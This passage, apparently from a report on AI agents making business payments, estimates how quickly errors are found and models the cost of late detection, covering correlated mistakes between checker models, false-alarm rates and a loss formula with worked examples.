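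A company can estimate how long it takes to find wrong payments by comparing the date of each one in its correction records with the date someone found it. The estimate will be too short because the records leave out errors that nobody has found yet. The company could also plant errors, as in tests of approvers, such as a duplicate payment to another of its own accounts, and time how long staff take to find them.

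### Using AI to look for errors

A company could have a second model check the first one's work, but this works badly if both make the same mistake. In the return-fee task, Opus charged the fees twice in five of eight attempts and Sol in seven of eight, and all 12 of those attempts produced the same wrong balance. If each Opus attempt were paired with each Sol attempt, the two would agree on that wrong balance in 35 of 64 pairs and on the right balance in at most three.

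The results of the partner task were more encouraging. Gemini and Grok made all 15 wrong divisions, with identical amounts each time, while Opus and Sol always divided the money correctly. Pairing Gemini with Opus would have caught the error, but pairing it with Grok usually would not have, and the bank couldn't have known beforehand which pair to choose.

Models that check for errors can also raise false alarms. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, took the financial statements of 43 large US companies and made altered copies, each with one wrong figure. Models then used a checklist of relationships to judge whether each set of statements was consistent. In nine of the 14 complete test runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the correct statements. A warning from such a checker gives almost no information about whether anything is wrong.

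The best run had no false alarms on the 43 correct statements. It caught every error when the figures were exact, and 79% when Panda rounded them as companies do in real accounts. That is a good result for statements, but even a low rate of false alarms matters when nearly all payments are correct. Suppose a checker catches 79% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct payments. Among 10,000 payments with 20 errors, it would flag about 16 errors and 100 correct payments. A person could review those 116 in a few hours instead of reviewing all 10,000.

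*AuditBench*, which tests models on auditing tasks, reports that they were weak at explaining and correcting the errors they detected. For a suspected duplicate payment, it may be safer for the model to flag the two payments and a person to decide whether to ask for the money back.

Ordinary software can find many common errors without a model. Duplicate payments and prices above the list price were the main cause of 110 of the 175 failed purchasing runs. Chen and colleagues recommend using software to compare each request with past receipts and published prices. For supplier payments, the software could search every night for equal amounts sent to the same account within 30 days. This would flag the second $48,000 payment by the next morning, along with some legitimate repeat payments such as rent.

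### The cost of finding errors late

Error rates, detection and recovery can be combined in one formula. Let *N* be the number of payments, *p* the share that are wrong and *A* the average amount of a wrong payment. In this formula, *q* is the share of errors that someone finds within the recall window, not the share of money recovered as in the earlier examples. The company recovers a share *r*₁ of the money if it finds the error within the window and *r*₂ if it doesn't. Its unrecovered loss is

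*N* × *p* × *A* × [1 − *q* × *r*₁ − (1 − *q*) × *r*₂].

As an invented example, suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a month, 0.2% of them are wrong, and the average wrong payment is $3,000. It sends $60,000 in error each month. Suppose it recovers 90% of the money from errors it finds in time and 30% from the rest. It loses $13,200 a month if it finds 80% of the errors in time, and $42,000 if it finds none in time.

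The company would have to cut its error rate from 0.2% to about 0.06% to reduce the larger loss to $13,200 without finding errors sooner. Improving an agent that much may be harder than checking payments more often.

How often the company checks largely determines *q*. ACH allows five banking days for a reversal to reach the payee's bank. Suppose the company needs one of those days to confirm the error and send the reversal, which leaves four to find it. The results below assume that wrong payments are spread evenly over time and that each check finds every error made since the previous check.

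| Time between checks | Share found in time | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| One banking day | 100% | $6,000 |
| Five banking days | 80% | $13,200 |
| 21 banking days, about a month | 19% | About $35,000 |

Checking weekly instead of monthly would save about $22,000 a month, less the cost of the extra checks. Real checks miss some errors, so the savings would be smaller. Monthly supplier statements are too infrequent for a weekly check, so the company would need to search for duplicates or get information from its suppliers more often.

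Faster detection matters less on a payment rail with no recall window. If a company pays by FedNow and has to ask the payee for the money in every case, *r*₁ and *r*₂ may be almost the same, so *q* has almost no effect on the result. Fast detection still helps if the payee is about to spend the money or disappear. On a blockchain with no one to appeal to, the company can reduce its loss mainly by making fewer or smaller errors.

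The least certain figure is *p*. Using Bank-World's 16% rate of approval violations would be a mistake, because Rupawalla chose those tasks to test agents, not to represent an ordinary month of payments. Before companies used agents, APQC found error rates of 0.8% at the best companies and 2% at the worst. At those rates, losses would be $52,800 and $132,000 a month if 80% of errors were found in time and the other figures stayed the same. A company's own estimate of *p* should also include faults outside the model, such as a duplicate payment after a restart.

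### What the formula leaves out

The formula's average can be a poor guide when one fault causes many errors. Suppose a software fault misdirects 1,000 payments once every 50 months, and nothing else goes wrong. The average is still 20 wrong payments a month, but in the month of the fault the company sends $3 million to the wrong places. It loses $300,000 if it finds the fault in time and $2.1 million if it doesn't. The identical wrong payments in Bank-World suggest that correlated errors are a real risk.

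Slow detection also lets a repeated error continue. Suppose a fault starts just after a check and causes ten wrong payments of $3,000 each banking day. With weekly checks, the company has made 50 wrong payments by the time it finds the fault, and 40 are recent enough to reverse. At the same recovery rates as before, it loses about $33,000. With monthly checks, it has made 210 wrong payments, and still only 40 are recent enough to reverse. It loses about $369,000, which is 11 times the loss with weekly checks, though the wait is only about four times as long.

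The recovery rate *r*₂ has to include errors that nobody ever finds. If the company recovers 30% of the money from errors it finds late, but never finds half of the errors it misses at first, *r*₂ is 15%. The loss with no timely detection then rises from $42,000 to $51,000. *A* should count only the mistaken part of a payment. When Opus paid the two suppliers $32,800 in total, the bank needed to recover only $21,320 because it owed the rest.

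The formula leaves out several costs. Staff spend time investigating errors and asking for refunds, and a dispute may damage a good supplier relationship. If a customer was underpaid, the company owes more money instead of recovering it. Late or missing payments can bring penalties. The formula also doesn't apply to mistaken trades, whose cost depends on price movements.
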